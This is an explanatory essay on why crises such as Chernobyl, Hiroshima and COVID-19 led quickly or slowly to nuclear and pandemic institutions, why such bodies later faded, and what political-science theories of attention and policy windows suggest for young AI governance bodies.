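# How crises built nuclear and pandemic institutions, why many were then neglected, and what this suggests for AI governance

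## The question, the main institutions and how to compare them

States manage the risks of nuclear war, reactor accidents and epidemics through a patchwork of treaties, agencies, laws and funds. Some were agreed within months of a crisis, while others took years. A reactor exploded at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, on 26 April 1986, and five months later the member states of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) adopted two conventions, one on reporting nuclear accidents and one on helping affected countries. COVID-19 began in 2019, but the World Health Assembly, the yearly meeting of World Health Organization (WHO) member states, adopted a pandemic agreement only in May 2025, according to PAHO's *World Health Assembly adopts historic Pandemic Agreement* (2025), a notice from WHO's regional office for the Americas. The scale of the harm does not explain the difference, since COVID-19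 killed far more people than any reactor accident. Official counts put its death toll at more than 7 million, a figure cited in a 2026 chapter on crises and AI governance from the London think tank Chatham House.

The contrast raises two questions. Why do governments build an institution quickly after some shocks, slowly after others, and not at all after the rest? And why do so many institutions later lose money, staff or members while the danger remains?

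*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviewed 43 scholarly works that draw on nuclear history for lessons about AI. A disaster can make evidence clear, but timing is a large part of the worry about AI. In July 2026 a UN panel of AI scientists warned that policymakers need evidence to govern AI well, but that clear evidence may arrive only after the chance to use it has passed (Xinhua, *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance*, 2026).

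### The main bodies

The central nuclear body is the IAEA, founded in 1957. It promotes civil nuclear energy and sends inspectors to check that states are not diverting material to weapons. Most of its inspection work supports the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. Under the treaty, nearly all states have promised never to acquire nuclear weapons, and the five that had already tested them promised to negotiate towards disarmament.

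WHO, founded in 1948, is the United Nations agency for health. The binding International Health Regulations (IHR) require its members to report outbreaks that could spread abroad and allow WHO to declare an international emergency, as it did for COVID-19 in January 2020. WHO cannot enforce the regulations, and Chatham House counts this weakness among the reasons for the poor global response to the pandemic.

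The AI bodies are much younger. An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI models and studies their risks. Britain founded the first in November 2023 and has since renamed it the AI Security Institute. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that it has no legal power to make companies hand over their models and depends on their goodwill. A network of such institutes has existed since 2024, with ten members including the United States, Japan, Kenya and the European Union, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

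In August 2025, the UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which issued the July warning. The Assembly appointed its 40 experts, who serve in a personal capacity. The panel's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) explains that the experts' yearly reports cover non-military AI and may inform policy but not prescribe it. Neither the panel nor the British institute can order a company to do anything.

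### Institution, trigger, neglect

Here, an institution is a standing body, treaty, law or fund with a mandate that outlasts the people who set it up. This excludes summits and emergency task forces, but deliberately includes both institutions that are hard to abolish and ones that are not. The convention on reporting nuclear accidents has 136 parties, according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident (Early Notification Convention)*, and would be very hard to undo. The British institute is a directorate inside a ministry, and a later government could presumably merge it into something else quickly.

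A trigger is an event that plausibly helped cause governments to propose or adopt an institution. Causation is hard to show because some notable event has always happened recently, but documents connecting the two can help. Watanabe recounts in *Multilateral conventions* (1987) that after Chernobyl the IAEA's governing board met in special session and called experts together to draft the two conventions urgently, so the causal link there is about as clear as such links get. A trigger can be a disaster, a near miss (an event that luck or late intervention kept from becoming a disaster), a weapons test, or a product launch that alarms ministers.

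Neglect means the loss of funding, staff, members, authority or compliance while the risk remains. If the risk has gone, winding a body down is sensible. Authority is the hardest of these losses to measure and may be the first to occur. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* (2026), Tony Oweke, who negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of developing countries, warns that scientific advisory bodies "lose authority and wither" when they mishandle the balance between credible science and political legitimacy. A change of name is weaker evidence of neglect. *Architecture Without an Architect?* (Chesterman, 2026) treats the renaming of the British and American safety institutes as part of a political retreat from safety. That may be right, but a renamed body with the same budget, staff and access has not yet suffered any of these losses.

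### Three stages of lag

Lag is the time from a trigger to an institution. It should be measured separately to three points: adoption, when states agree on a text or a government creates a body; entry into force, when the text begins to bind the states that have ratified it; and working operation, when someone is doing the job.

The Chernobyl conventions show how far apart these can be. Two IAEA officials, Franz-Nikolaus Flakus and Larry Johnson, give the dates in the IAEA Bulletin (1998). Adoption took five months, which is accurate but makes the response look faster than any of the later dates would. The reporting convention entered into force one month after adoption, and the assistance convention in February 1987. But the emergency centre that must receive and pass on the reports did not formally begin operating until 1989, about three years after the accident.

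In other cases the long delay comes between adoption and entry into force. States adopted a convention on liability for nuclear damage in 1963, and it entered into force in 1977, according to Watanabe. The pandemic agreement is stuck at an earlier stage. According to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026), states cannot sign it until they have finished an annex on sharing dangerous pathogens and the vaccines developed from them, which they now hope to put to the Assembly in May 2027. The agreement then needs 60 ratifications to enter into force. A single figure for lag combines delays that probably have different causes: disagreement among negotiators before adoption, slow or unwilling legislatures before entry into force, and a shortage of money or technical staff before operation.

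The starting date also affects how long a response appears to take. WHO's members adopted the pandemic agreement about five years and four months after WHO declared an emergency. IISD's *WHO Member States Adopt Pandemic Agreement* says they set up a negotiating body in December 2021, and counting from then gives under three and a half years. Both counts are valid, but a comparison of two cases has to count from the same kind of event in each, and the natural choice is the shock itself.

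A treaty can go unused even when it is in force and has a working office behind it. By 1998 no state had formally invoked the reporting convention, which Flakus and Johnson attribute to a lack of need. Such idleness is harmless. But there was a need after the Fukushima reactor accident of 2011, and the news agency AFP reported in *Nuclear watchdog slams Japan reaction to Fukushima* (2011) that IAEA experts criticised Japan for never implementing the agency's convention on nuclear emergencies. The stages can also happen out of order. Brazil received help under the assistance convention in 1987, after a radiation accident in the city of Goiânia, two years before the emergency centre formally opened.

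### Five questions for every case

Chatham House's chapter names four factors that determine whether a crisis leads to effective governance: how people frame the event, whether someone has the authority to act, whether channels for coordination already exist, and whether the main actors' incentives align. The five questions below cover much of the same material but are easier to answer from documents, and they add one about checking.

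1. Was the event visible? A sudden event with a date and a place gives the public and officials the same thing to look at. Slow harms don't. Chesterman's example is climate change, where scientific agreement about the problem is fairly clear and action remains difficult.

2. Did it hurt or frighten the powerful? Chatham House thinks lasting reform is likeliest when harm falls on all the major powers alike, since nobody can then treat it as someone else's failure. Fear can do the work without any accident. Hatz reports an argument by Boudreaux and colleagues that the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only once the United States and the Soviet Union were each vulnerable to the other and both saw a benefit in keeping further states from getting the bomb.

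3. Did a forum or draft text already exist? After Chernobyl, experts from 62 countries produced both draft conventions within five weeks. That sounds miraculous until one learns from Watanabe that the IAEA had issued guidelines on mutual assistance in 1984 and on reporting accidents in 1985. The Soviet Union itself had helped to write the reporting guidelines, according to the Los Angeles Times (1986).

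4. Who could decide without a veto? A veto point is a person, chamber or state whose refusal alone can stop a decision. Going around veto points buys speed, often at the price of strength. The British government could set up its AI institute as a directorate, but a power to compel companies to share models would need legislation.

5. Could others check compliance? Verification means checking by inspection or measurement that the parties keep an agreement. Radioactive fallout drifts over borders, where foreign instruments pick it up, so a state that conceals a large accident runs a real risk of exposure. Software leaves no such plume, and critics of the nuclear analogy whom Hatz cites make much of how hard AI development is to detect.

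The answers have to come from evidence that predates the outcome. This is fairly easy for the third question, because drafts are dated, but much harder for the second. Anyone who knows that a treaty followed will be tempted to infer that leaders were frightened, and then to use that fear to explain the treaty.

### The crises that produced nothing

Most writers on this subject start with existing institutions and look back for the crisis behind each one. Chesterman, for example, writes that "major change in the institutions of global order requires crisis" and lists the League of Nations after the First World War, the United Nations after the Second, and the IAEA after Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Each pairing is reasonable, but such a list can't show how often crises lead to institutions, because it leaves out the crises that produced none.

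The political scientist Barbara Geddes explained in *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get* (1990) that researchers who choose cases because they share an outcome can find out what those cases have in common, but not whether the same features are just as common where the outcome did not occur. For example, scholars had noticed that fast-growing countries such as Taiwan, South Korea and Singapore kept their trade unions weak, and concluded that repressing labour helps growth. Geddes scored labour repression in developing countries on a four-point scale. Within East Asia, the scores accounted for 56 per cent of the variation in growth rates. Across a much larger sample of developing countries, they accounted for only 7 per cent, and more repression was associated with slightly slower growth.

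Another of Geddes's tests bears more directly on crises. The sociologist Theda Skocpol had argued that foreign military threats help to bring on revolutions, drawing mainly on France, Russia and China. Geddes looked at Latin American countries with the kind of landowning class and peasant villages that Skocpol's theory calls for. To avoid disputes over which countries were threatened, she counted only lost wars that ended in invasion or loss of territory, and allowed twenty years for a revolution to follow. Of eight such defeats, only Bolivia's in 1935 was followed by a revolution, in 1952. Mexico in 1910 and Nicaragua in 1979 had revolutions without such a defeat. Geddes did not claim to have refuted Skocpol, since her own cases were not a random sample and her measure of threat was crude. But someone who had studied only Bolivia would have been quite sure of the link. Any history of institutions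 that begins with a crisis such as Chernobyl likewise risks overstating the link between crises and new institutions.

The claim that institutions require a crisis is often confused with the claim that crises produce institutions, but the two need different tests. We can test the first by looking for institutions that were created without a crisis. The British AI institute may be one, since no AI disaster preceded it. (A defender of Chesterman can reply that the institute is not "major change", but that reply depends mostly on what counts as "major".) To test the second, we need a list of crises that includes those that produced no institutions.

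Geddes also warns that the conclusion drawn from a history can depend on when the history ends. The economist Albert Hirschman ended a study of Chilean inflation in 1961, after two years of low figures, and suggested that countries eventually learn to control it. Chile's later inflation did not support this. Judgements about neglect are open to the same error, because an institution that looks healthy three years after its founding may still be neglected later. Every AI institution is too new to rule this out.

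The remedy is to include silent cases, meaning shocks after which governments built little or nothing. One example is WannaCry, a malicious program that in May 2017 locked more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day and cost Britain's National Health Service £92 million. The attack was visible and hurt a powerful state, yet Chatham House finds that it led to minimal international governance, and blames the lack of any institution with jurisdiction or prepared mechanisms. So visibility and harm are not sufficient. Having a draft ready is not sufficient either, since the IAEA circulated model agreements on emergency assistance in 1967, and for nearly two decades they led only to scattered bilateral deals in Europe. COVID-19 was visible and harmful, and governments had a forum in WHO, but the outcome is still incomplete.

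Whether a crisis counts as having led to no response depends on which responses are counted. *Insights and Pitfalls* (1996), by the political scientists David Collier and James Mahoney, traces many disputes about biased case selection to disagreement over how to define the outcome and which cases belong in the comparison. After the WannaCry attack, for example, almost nothing changed internationally, but Britain centralised its response to cyber emergencies. A comparison therefore has to specify whether it covers national or international responses before any cases are counted.

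Silent cases are more useful for ruling out explanations than for ranking those that remain. Five yes-or-no questions allow 32 combinations of answers, and there are too few well-documented nuclear and epidemic crises to cover them all, so a tally can't show how much each condition contributes. The silent cases we know about are also the prominent ones, such as WannaCry. Few people write about treaties that nobody proposed, and governments often keep near misses secret, so any list of silent cases is almost certainly too short.

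## Theories of why crises produce institutions and why attention fades

Political scientists have tried to describe the steps by which a shock leads to a law or an agency, so that others can check whether they occurred. Most of this work concerns American domestic policy in the twentieth century, so applying it to treaties, where no government can outvote another, requires some care.

### Alarm, cost and boredom

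The best-known account of fading attention comes from the economist Anthony Downs (1972), in *Up and Down with Ecology*. He argued that public concern about most domestic problems goes through five stages, largely regardless of whether the problem itself is getting better or worse:

1. Pre-problem. A bad condition exists and some experts are alarmed, but the public hardly notices. Conditions are usually worse now than they will be once people care.
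2. Alarmed discovery and euphoric enthusiasm. Often after a dramatic series of events, the public takes fright and expects a solution soon.
3. Realising the cost. A real solution turns out to need a lot of money, and sacrifices from people who benefit from things as they are. Much smog, for example, comes from cars that millions of people want to keep driving.
4. Decline. Some people are discouraged, some push the subject out of their minds because it feels threatening, and others are bored. By now another issue is usually reaching stage 2.
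5. Post-problem. Interest returns only in spasms, but the bodies that governments set up during the alarm carry on.

Downs's theory implies that governments have only a short time to create institutions. Writers often cite him to explain neglect, but he was fairly optimistic that new institutions would last, writing that they "almost always persist". His example was the Office of Economic Opportunity, the federal anti-poverty agency, which was still running in 1972 on far less money than its task required. Congress replaced it in 1975 and abolished its successor in 1981. Downs had drawn his conclusion too early, much as Hirschman did about Chilean inflation.

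He thought a problem was likely to go through the cycle if it harmed only a minority, arose from arrangements that benefited a majority or a powerful few, and was not exciting or had stopped being so. Nuclear and epidemic risks only partly fit this description. Nearly everyone is exposed to a pandemic, but almost nobody is suffering from one between outbreaks, and a reactor that is working properly is not exciting.

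Peters and Hogwood (1985), in *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle*, tested Downs's theory. They coded 2,071 changes to US federal organisations between March 1933 and July 1982, recording whether the government had created, replaced or abolished a body. Almost every policy area had a clear peak decade. Defence had 61 per cent of its changes in the 1940s, and the environment had 67 per cent between 1970 and mid-1982. In the areas where they could compare activity before and after the peak, it was on average 66 per cent higher afterwards. This supports Downs's view that an issue does not sink back into obscurity.

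The test has two weaknesses. It groups data by decade, but attention may last only months. It also doesn't measure neglect, since an agency that loses half its staff but keeps its name and structure adds nothing to the data. Peters and Hogwood deliberately excluded budgets because spending can change for reasons unrelated to political interest. That is sensible for measuring attention, but it leaves out a possible sign of neglect.

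Their data show how often governments replace what they built in a hurry. In commerce, which included labour, replacements rose from 38 per cent of all changes in the 1930s to 76 per cent in the 1940s. One reason, they suggest, is that governments make mistakes when they do a lot in a short time. They also doubt that crises imposed from outside follow Downs's cycle in the same way, since the Second World War would not have ended if the public had lost interest in it.

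Andrew Price-Smith and Jackson Porecca proposed a version of the theory for epidemics, the "fear-apathy cycle", in 2016, and the health-policy scholar Ashley Fox applied it to COVID-19 in 2020. The cycle rests on two mental shortcuts. People judge how likely an event is by how easily they can recall examples, and they overestimate or underestimate the odds of the worst case. SARS killed nearly 800 people after it emerged in 2002, and then health workers contained it. On this account, people remembered an epidemic that fizzled out and forgot the work that had stopped it.

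A theory that predicts both panic and apathy has to specify when to expect each. Fox explains the difference by the characteristics of the disease. People found COVID-19 easy to underrate because it had flu-like symptoms and mostly spared children, whereas Zika caused great alarm because it harmed unborn babies. This explanation could at least be tested against the next outbreak.

### Problems, solutions and politics

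Downs explains why bursts of attention are short, but not why only some of them leave an institution behind. The political scientist John Kingdon addressed that question in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), using evidence from American health and transport policy. *Kingdon's Multiple Streams Approach* (Cairney and Jones, 2016) gives a careful account of his argument.

Kingdon described three streams that run more or less independently. In the problem stream, attention shifts from one problem to another, sometimes because of a disaster. In the policy stream, specialists propose, criticise and revise solutions until they become acceptable, which can take years. In the politics stream, elections, interest groups and the public mood determine whether those in power want to act. A policy window is the brief period in which all three can be joined. If no workable proposal exists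 when a disaster comes, attention has usually moved on before anyone can write one.

So the solution often has to exist before the problem becomes urgent. Kingdon used the term "policy entrepreneurs" for people who develop a proposal and then look for a problem to attach it to. He compared them to surfers, who can position themselves for a big wave but can't create one. The IAEA's guidelines of 1984 and 1985 fit this description well because they were ready when the Chernobyl reactor exploded. Its model agreements of 1967 fit too, because they were ready but no crisis created an opening for them.

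Chatham House, looking at other crises, similarly finds that they speed up the use of existing mechanisms but rarely create mechanisms from scratch. After the financial crisis of 2007–08, for instance, governments set up the Financial Stability Board as the successor to the Financial Stability Forum.

Policy windows can close because the problem seems to have been fixed, the crisis passes, a key person leaves or people fail to settle on one proposal, according to Commons Library's *Assessing and opening policy windows*, a guide that summarises Kingdon. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) adds that a window can close before a workable solution has enough evidence behind it. This is a particular danger with new technologies, which, as David Collingridge observed in 1980, are easiest to control before anyone knows what needs controlling.

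Kingdon wrote mostly about how proposals get onto the agenda, and much less about what happens to institutions afterwards. But his model can also be applied to how institutions are dismantled. The three streams also align when a new government dislikes an agency, has a plan to merge it and faces a public worried about spending. On this reading, changes of government should threaten an institution more than a slow decline in public interest.

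### Long stability and sudden change

Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones, in *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993), were less convinced that change requires years of drafting. They borrowed the term "punctuated equilibrium" from evolutionary biology, where it describes species that change little for long periods and then change quickly. They start from the premise that a legislature or a cabinet can attend to only a few issues at once. It leaves the rest to small groups of officials, legislators and interested companies, who usually agree with one another and make few changes. When the legislature or cabinet does take up an issue, people with other views get involved, and the old arrangement can collapse.

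Their leading example was civil nuclear power in the United States. A federal commission, a friendly congressional committee and the industry had run it since the 1950s with little interference. Opponents then took their case to the courts, state regulators and other committees, and by the mid-1970s the arrangement had broken down. The reactor accident at Three Mile Island came in 1979, too late to have caused the change.

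Cairney and Jones contrast Kingdon's view with that of Baumgartner and Jones. Kingdon expected new policies to be consistent with existing practice, because specialists have already removed whatever would give offence. Baumgartner and Jones thought that a decision could move to a venue with no attachment to existing policy, and that a radical proposal might succeed there without such changes. A venue here is any body with the authority to decide, such as a court, a ministry or an international assembly.

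They also expected many tiny changes, a few enormous ones, and fewer medium-sized ones than a bell curve would give. *The Politics of Attention* (2005) found that pattern in annual changes to American federal spending. This suggests that an agency nobody is watching should be fairly safe, since its budget will stay close to last year's, until attention returns and is hostile.

Historians of institutions have a related idea, the critical juncture. Giovanni Capoccia and Daniel Kelemen, in *The Study of Critical Junctures* (2007), define it as a period, short compared with how long its consequences last, in which people's choices are much more likely than usual to affect the outcome. A six-month negotiation that fixes the rules for fifty years is short in this sense. Rules, habits and interests normally limit what anyone can do, but those limits loosen during a critical juncture.

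Under their definition, a period can be a critical juncture even if nothing changes, as when leaders seriously consider a large reform and then reject it. This is useful for the silent cases, because researchers can use the archives to find out which options leaders considered, who backed them, and how close they came to being adopted. It also guards against assuming that the outcome was inevitable.

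The prediction about neglect is that founding choices last, because staff, members and clients adapt to the first design and then resist changing it. An institution that starts without inspectors will probably go on without them. It may also become less effective because its rules stay the same while the world they were written for changes, which Wolfgang Streeck and Kathleen Thelen call "drift" in *Beyond Continuity* (2005).

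### Which disasters get attention

In *After Disaster*, Thomas Birkland compared earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents in the United States to find out why some disasters have more political influence than others. According to MIT OpenCourseWare lecture slides on his model, the attention an event gets depends on news coverage, deaths and damage, the scope of the disaster, how many groups speak up about it, and whether those groups favour or oppose existing policy.

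The model worked better for earthquakes than for hurricanes, and his analysis of congressional testimony suggests why. Witnesses at hearings about a particular earthquake talked mostly about disaster relief, but at hearings not tied to a particular event, the main topic was the National Earthquake Hazards Reduction Program, which Congress created in 1977 to limit future damage. For hurricanes, relief was the main topic in both kinds of hearing. Earthquakes had a standing programme and scientists and engineers who cared about it, so Congress heard about prevention even in years without a damaging earthquake. Hurricanes had no equivalent. An institution may therefore help produce the attention that sustains it, an effect that Downs's cycle leaves out.

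Oil and nuclear accidents also differed in their political results. The tanker *Exxon Valdez* spilled oil off Alaska in March 1989, and the visible damage ended a fourteen-year deadlock over oil-spill legislation. Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act in August 1990. Birkland found that Three Mile Island, whose effects were intangible, had less concrete results. Visibility is a reasonable explanation, but the cases also differed in other ways. Congress had been debating oil-spill bills since the mid-1970s, so it had drafts ready, as Kingdon would expect. And by 1979 the two sides in the nuclear dispute had been fighting for years, so fewer people were still open to being persuaded by an accident.

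Birkland later made much the same criticism of his own original models. In *Multiple Streams, Focusing Events, and the Policy Process*, a conference paper from about fifteen years after his first work on the subject, he wrote that they had looked at the attributes of events and ignored the state of the policy and politics streams.

### Why prevention loses money in quiet years

These theories all concern attention or choice. Economists offer another explanation, in which people might not pay for prevention even when they are all attentive to the risk. Prevention is often a public good, meaning that a provider can't withhold it from those who didn't contribute, and one person's protection doesn't reduce another's. Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that large groups tend to supply too little of such a good because each member gains by leaving the cost to the others.

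In an example with invented numbers, a disaster has a 2 per cent chance of happening in any year and would cost $1 trillion, so the expected loss is $20 billion a year. A programme costing $5 billion a year would halve that loss, so its expected benefit is $10 billion a year, twice its cost.

The chance that a four-year term passes with no disaster is 0.98^4, or about 92 per cent. In those terms, the official in charge spends $20 billion and has no visible benefit to show for it. In the other 8 per cent, the programme prevents $500 billion of damage, but the public sees the $500 billion that remains, and some people will say the programme failed.

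Success is even harder to see if the programme makes the disaster less likely rather than less damaging. Halving the yearly chance of disaster to 1 per cent has the same expected benefit, and it raises the share of terms with no disaster from about 92 to about 96 per cent. The programme therefore prevents disaster in roughly one term in 26, but nobody can tell which terms those are.

Short terms alone don't quite explain neglect. Over four years the programme's expected benefit is $40 billion and its cost is $20 billion, so an official who cared only about the present term, but weighed the odds correctly, would still fund it. There must be another cause. Voters may judge officials by what happened rather than by the risk they ran, a question that experiments and election data can address. Or the programme may take so long to build that its benefits arrive under a different official.

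The international version is worse. Suppose 50 equal countries share the programme. If they each pay $100 million a year, they each get $200 million in expected benefit, so all of them gain. But if risk falls in proportion to spending, one country's $100 million produces $200 million of benefit worldwide, and that country receives only $4 million of it. A country that doesn't pay therefore comes out $96 million ahead, whatever the others do.

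The result changes when exposure is unequal. A country that would bear 60 per cent of the loss has an expected benefit of $6 billion a year, and would rationally pay the entire $5 billion while the other 49 contributed nothing. Olson similarly expected large members to carry a disproportionate share. If he was right, international bodies would tend to depend on a few big funders and suffer badly when one of them loses interest.

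The public-good argument explains why countries pay too little, but not why they agreed on conventions in 1986 rather than 1985, because the incentive to free-ride is the same the day after a disaster as the day before. Not all prevention is a public good, either, since a country that stockpiles vaccines mainly protects itself. And countries sometimes have an incentive to pay for others. Scott Barrett's *Why Cooperate?* (2007) points out that eradication fails if a single country lets the disease circulate, which gives rich states a selfish reason to fund the work in poor ones.

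### Windows in hindsight

One objection to the idea of policy windows is that people identify them only in hindsight. They can explain any reform's success by saying that Kingdon's streams converged, and any failure by saying that they did not. Used this way, the theory is compatible with every outcome and cannot predict which will occur. The same objection applies to critical junctures, since nobody living through one can know how long its consequences will last.

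Much of the research does little to answer that question. Cairney and Jones report that an earlier review examined 1,933 works that had cited Kingdon since 2000, found 311 that applied the theory, and judged most of those superficial. They then read 41 studies, drawn mainly from a specialist's list of good examples, and found few that connected their results to wider theory. They attribute this partly to how easy the theory is to use, since a researcher can read one book, or a couple of chapters, and write a publishable case study without testing a hypothesis.

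Defenders reply that the looseness comes from how people apply the theory and can be fixed. DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis published a guide in 2024 to defining and measuring the theory's terms consistently. In *Kingdon's multiple streams framework*, Cairney (2024) doubts that this approach will spread far, because rigour appeals to a small core of specialists and most people who use the theory have bought only Kingdon's own work.

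I think a better reply is that the theory can make conditional predictions even though it can't give dates. Some policy windows open on a schedule, as when a new government takes office. Disasters don't, but someone can still ask beforehand what would be ready if one came. An observer in 1985 could have listed the IAEA's two sets of guidelines and guessed that a reactor accident would lead to agreements on reporting and assistance, without knowing that one would happen the following April. That forecast could have been proved wrong, unlike an explanation made after the fact. Punctuated equilibrium similarly predicts how often large changes should occur relative to small ones, but not when they will occur.

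### Where the theories disagree

Kingdon disagrees with Baumgartner and Jones about whether institutions created soon after a shock depend on earlier drafts. If Kingdon is right, nearly all institutions that governments adopt within months of a shock should have a text or detailed proposal that predates it. A strong, novel institution that appeared quickly without one, after the decision had moved to a new venue, would support Baumgartner and Jones.

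Several of these theories imply different budget patterns, so budgets in quiet years can help distinguish them. The fear-apathy cycle implies a surge during an outbreak and a fall soon after. Punctuated equilibrium implies long flat stretches with occasional sharp cuts or increases. The public-good argument implies contributions that are always too low, with the sharpest losses when a large funder leaves. Downs would expect an institution to survive on less money than its task needs, so the closure of many such institutions while the danger remained would be evidence against his theory.

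The theories also differ on how much the scale of a disaster should matter. Birkland's early model gives weight to deaths and damage, so a very large epidemic should do more for reform than a reactor accident that kills few people. Olson would focus on who would bear the next loss, and whether any one country would bear enough of it to pay for prevention on its own. Kingdon would look first at which policy proposals had already been written.

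Finally, if founding choices lock in, a weak design accepted in a hurry will stay weak, so it may be worth holding out for a better one. Peters and Hogwood's finding that agencies are frequently replaced suggests that a weak design can be fixed later, at least within one government that can reorganise its own agencies. A treaty that needs dozens of ratifications is much harder to replace, so getting the first version right probably matters more.

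## Nuclear weapons: quick national control, failed world control and later partial treaties

The destruction of Hiroshima on 6 August 1945 led the US Congress to pass a strong law on nuclear technology within a year. In 1946 the United States also proposed an international authority over the technology, far stronger than anything states have accepted since. The United Nations debated the proposal for more than three years but did not set up an authority. Later agreements between states were much narrower, and some came within months of a crisis.

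### Control at home

According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, the Senate approved the Atomic Energy Act on 1 June 1946, the House approved it on 20 July, and President Harry Truman signed it on 1 August. That was five days short of a year after the bombing of Hiroshima. The act moved the weapons programme from the Army to a five-member civilian commission, which took over on 1 January 1947, just under 17 months after the bombing.

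The act gave the government ownership of fissionable material (the uranium and plutonium that can sustain a chain reaction) and the power to license nuclear facilities. *The Baruch Plan* (Wu, 1972), a study written for Congress, describes this as an unprecedented intrusion into private enterprise. The act also barred the exchange of industrial nuclear information with other countries until Congress was satisfied that international safeguards worked.

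War Department lawyers drafted a bill in July 1945, before the public knew that the bomb existed, and a version of it reached Congress that October. *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, from The President and the Bomb, recounts that Congress, and eventually Truman, rejected this Army-backed bill because it gave the military too much power. The scientists who had built the bomb also campaigned hard against it. Having a draft ready started the debate early but did not settle it. A new Senate committee, with no stake in the Army's arrangements, wrote a quite different law. This outcome is closer to what Baumgartner and Jones would expect than to what Kingdon describes.

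Stalin's government moved even faster. On 20 August 1945, two weeks after Hiroshima, it created a special committee to build a Soviet bomb. Both institutions served national power at least as much as safety, and neither needed a foreign government's consent.

### The plan for an international authority

Some people had thought about world control before Hiroshima but had not got far. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr warned Roosevelt and Churchill of an arms race in 1944 and urged them to approach the Soviet Union. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, a history of these negotiations, note that Bohr's memorandum gave no specifics on inspection or on what to do with existing weapons. They blame the shortage of serious plans largely on secrecy. Kingdon's specialists can't refine proposals for a problem that hardly anyone knows about.

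The UN General Assembly created an Atomic Energy Commission on 24 January 1946, less than six months after Hiroshima and without a dissenting vote, but the commission's only job was to make proposals. The Soviet Union had agreed to the commission on condition that it answer to the Security Council in matters affecting security. According to the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*, the Soviet Union set this condition because it had a veto in the Security Council, while most members of the General Assembly leaned towards the United States.

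The US government then needed a proposal, so the secretary of state, James Byrnes, appointed a committee under his deputy, Dean Acheson. The committee recruited a board of consultants chaired by David Lilienthal, the head of a public power company. The board's leading member was J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that designed the bomb. The board delivered its plan, *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), on 16 March, about two months after starting work.

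The Acheson–Lilienthal Report argued that inspection alone could not stop nations from using nuclear power plants to build bombs. Most of the steps towards a nuclear power station are also steps towards a bomb, so inspectors would have to work out what each national plant was really for. The report therefore proposed an Atomic Development Authority that would own the world's uranium and thorium mines and run every dangerous plant. Anyone else running such a plant would be breaking the rules, whatever they said it was for. The authority would spread its plants among countries so that no single state would end up with all of them if the scheme collapsed.

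Nations could still do research and generate power, using fuel that the authority had "denatured" by mixing in another isotope to make it useless for bombs. Other scientists soon argued, correctly, that this was impractical. According to the report itself, a skilled and determined state could reverse the process. Under the plan, the United States would hand over its information and plants in stages, and its bombs last.

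Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier whom Congress trusted, to present the plan. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" and changed the plan himself. He reduced the authority's ownership of mining, left more to private companies, and added penalties. Opening the negotiations on 14 June 1946, he demanded "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" for violators and said that no state could use its Security Council veto to escape it (Baruch, 1946, *The Baruch Plan*). The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones only once a system of control was working. Six days later, Truman told reporters that he endorsed every provision (transcript, Truman Library, 1946).

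On 19 June the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. States would ban nuclear weapons and destroy existing ones within three months of the treaty taking effect, before setting up a system of control. Each state would punish violators under its own laws, and the veto would stay.

Each order left one side exposed. Under the American plan, the Soviet Union would have to open its territory to foreigners while the United States still had bombs, and the Americans could walk out once they knew where the Soviet facilities were. Under the Soviet plan, the United States would give up its bombs before anyone could check whether the Soviet Union was building them. Henry Wallace, Truman's secretary of commerce, complained that the Soviet Union had only two things to bargain with, American ignorance of its uranium deposits and its scientific progress, and that Baruch was asking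 it to give up both at the start.

The veto dispute took up much of the negotiation, although it probably mattered less. Acheson and Wallace both pointed out that if a great power broke the treaty, the others could respond as they liked, including by going to war, whatever the Security Council did. Baruch found it hard to give way because he had told the American public that the point was vital.

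At the end of December 1946 the commission approved a report based largely on the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The report could not take effect without Soviet consent. In September 1947 the commission approved a second report, again with ten votes, but this time the Soviet Union voted against it. In the summer of 1948 the Soviet Union vetoed a Security Council resolution approving the commission's reports. That autumn the General Assembly endorsed the majority plan in a non-binding resolution, by 40 votes to 6 with 4 abstentions.

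The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949. (Wu dates the test to 23 September, but that is the day Truman announced it.) The UN talks stopped that November. The test badly frightened American leaders, who responded by building more weapons, including the hydrogen bomb, which Truman approved in January 1950. Zaidi and Dafoe put the number of nuclear weapons at fewer than 20 in 1947 and more than 10,000 by 1959.

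### Why support was broad but weak

Surprisingly, the US government proposed giving up the most powerful weapon in the world while no other country had it. Zaidi and Dafoe find several reasons why such a radical plan became official policy. People expected the next war to destroy whole cities. The last war had discredited ordinary diplomacy, and governments were already founding new international organisations. Atomic scientists also had enormous prestige, which they used to promote international control.

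But the scheme's supporters had different motives. Some believed in it, while others, whom Zaidi and Dafoe call realists, thought mainly about national power and saw benefits in negotiating even if the talks failed. They expected talks to reassure a worried public, and the Soviet Union could be blamed for a failure. Byrnes set up the Acheson committee partly to stop Congress from taking over the issue. Baruch's team preferred no agreement to a compromise because they thought that without one the United States would stay ahead for decades.

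Opinions also changed quickly. Within nine months, Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, went from demanding Soviet concessions in return for nuclear information to proposing, just before he retired, a simple agreement between the great powers. Zaidi and Dafoe suggest that people seeking support for idealistic policies look for officials who are about to leave office. That may be good advice, but it rests on the cases of Stimson and, less clearly, Byrnes.

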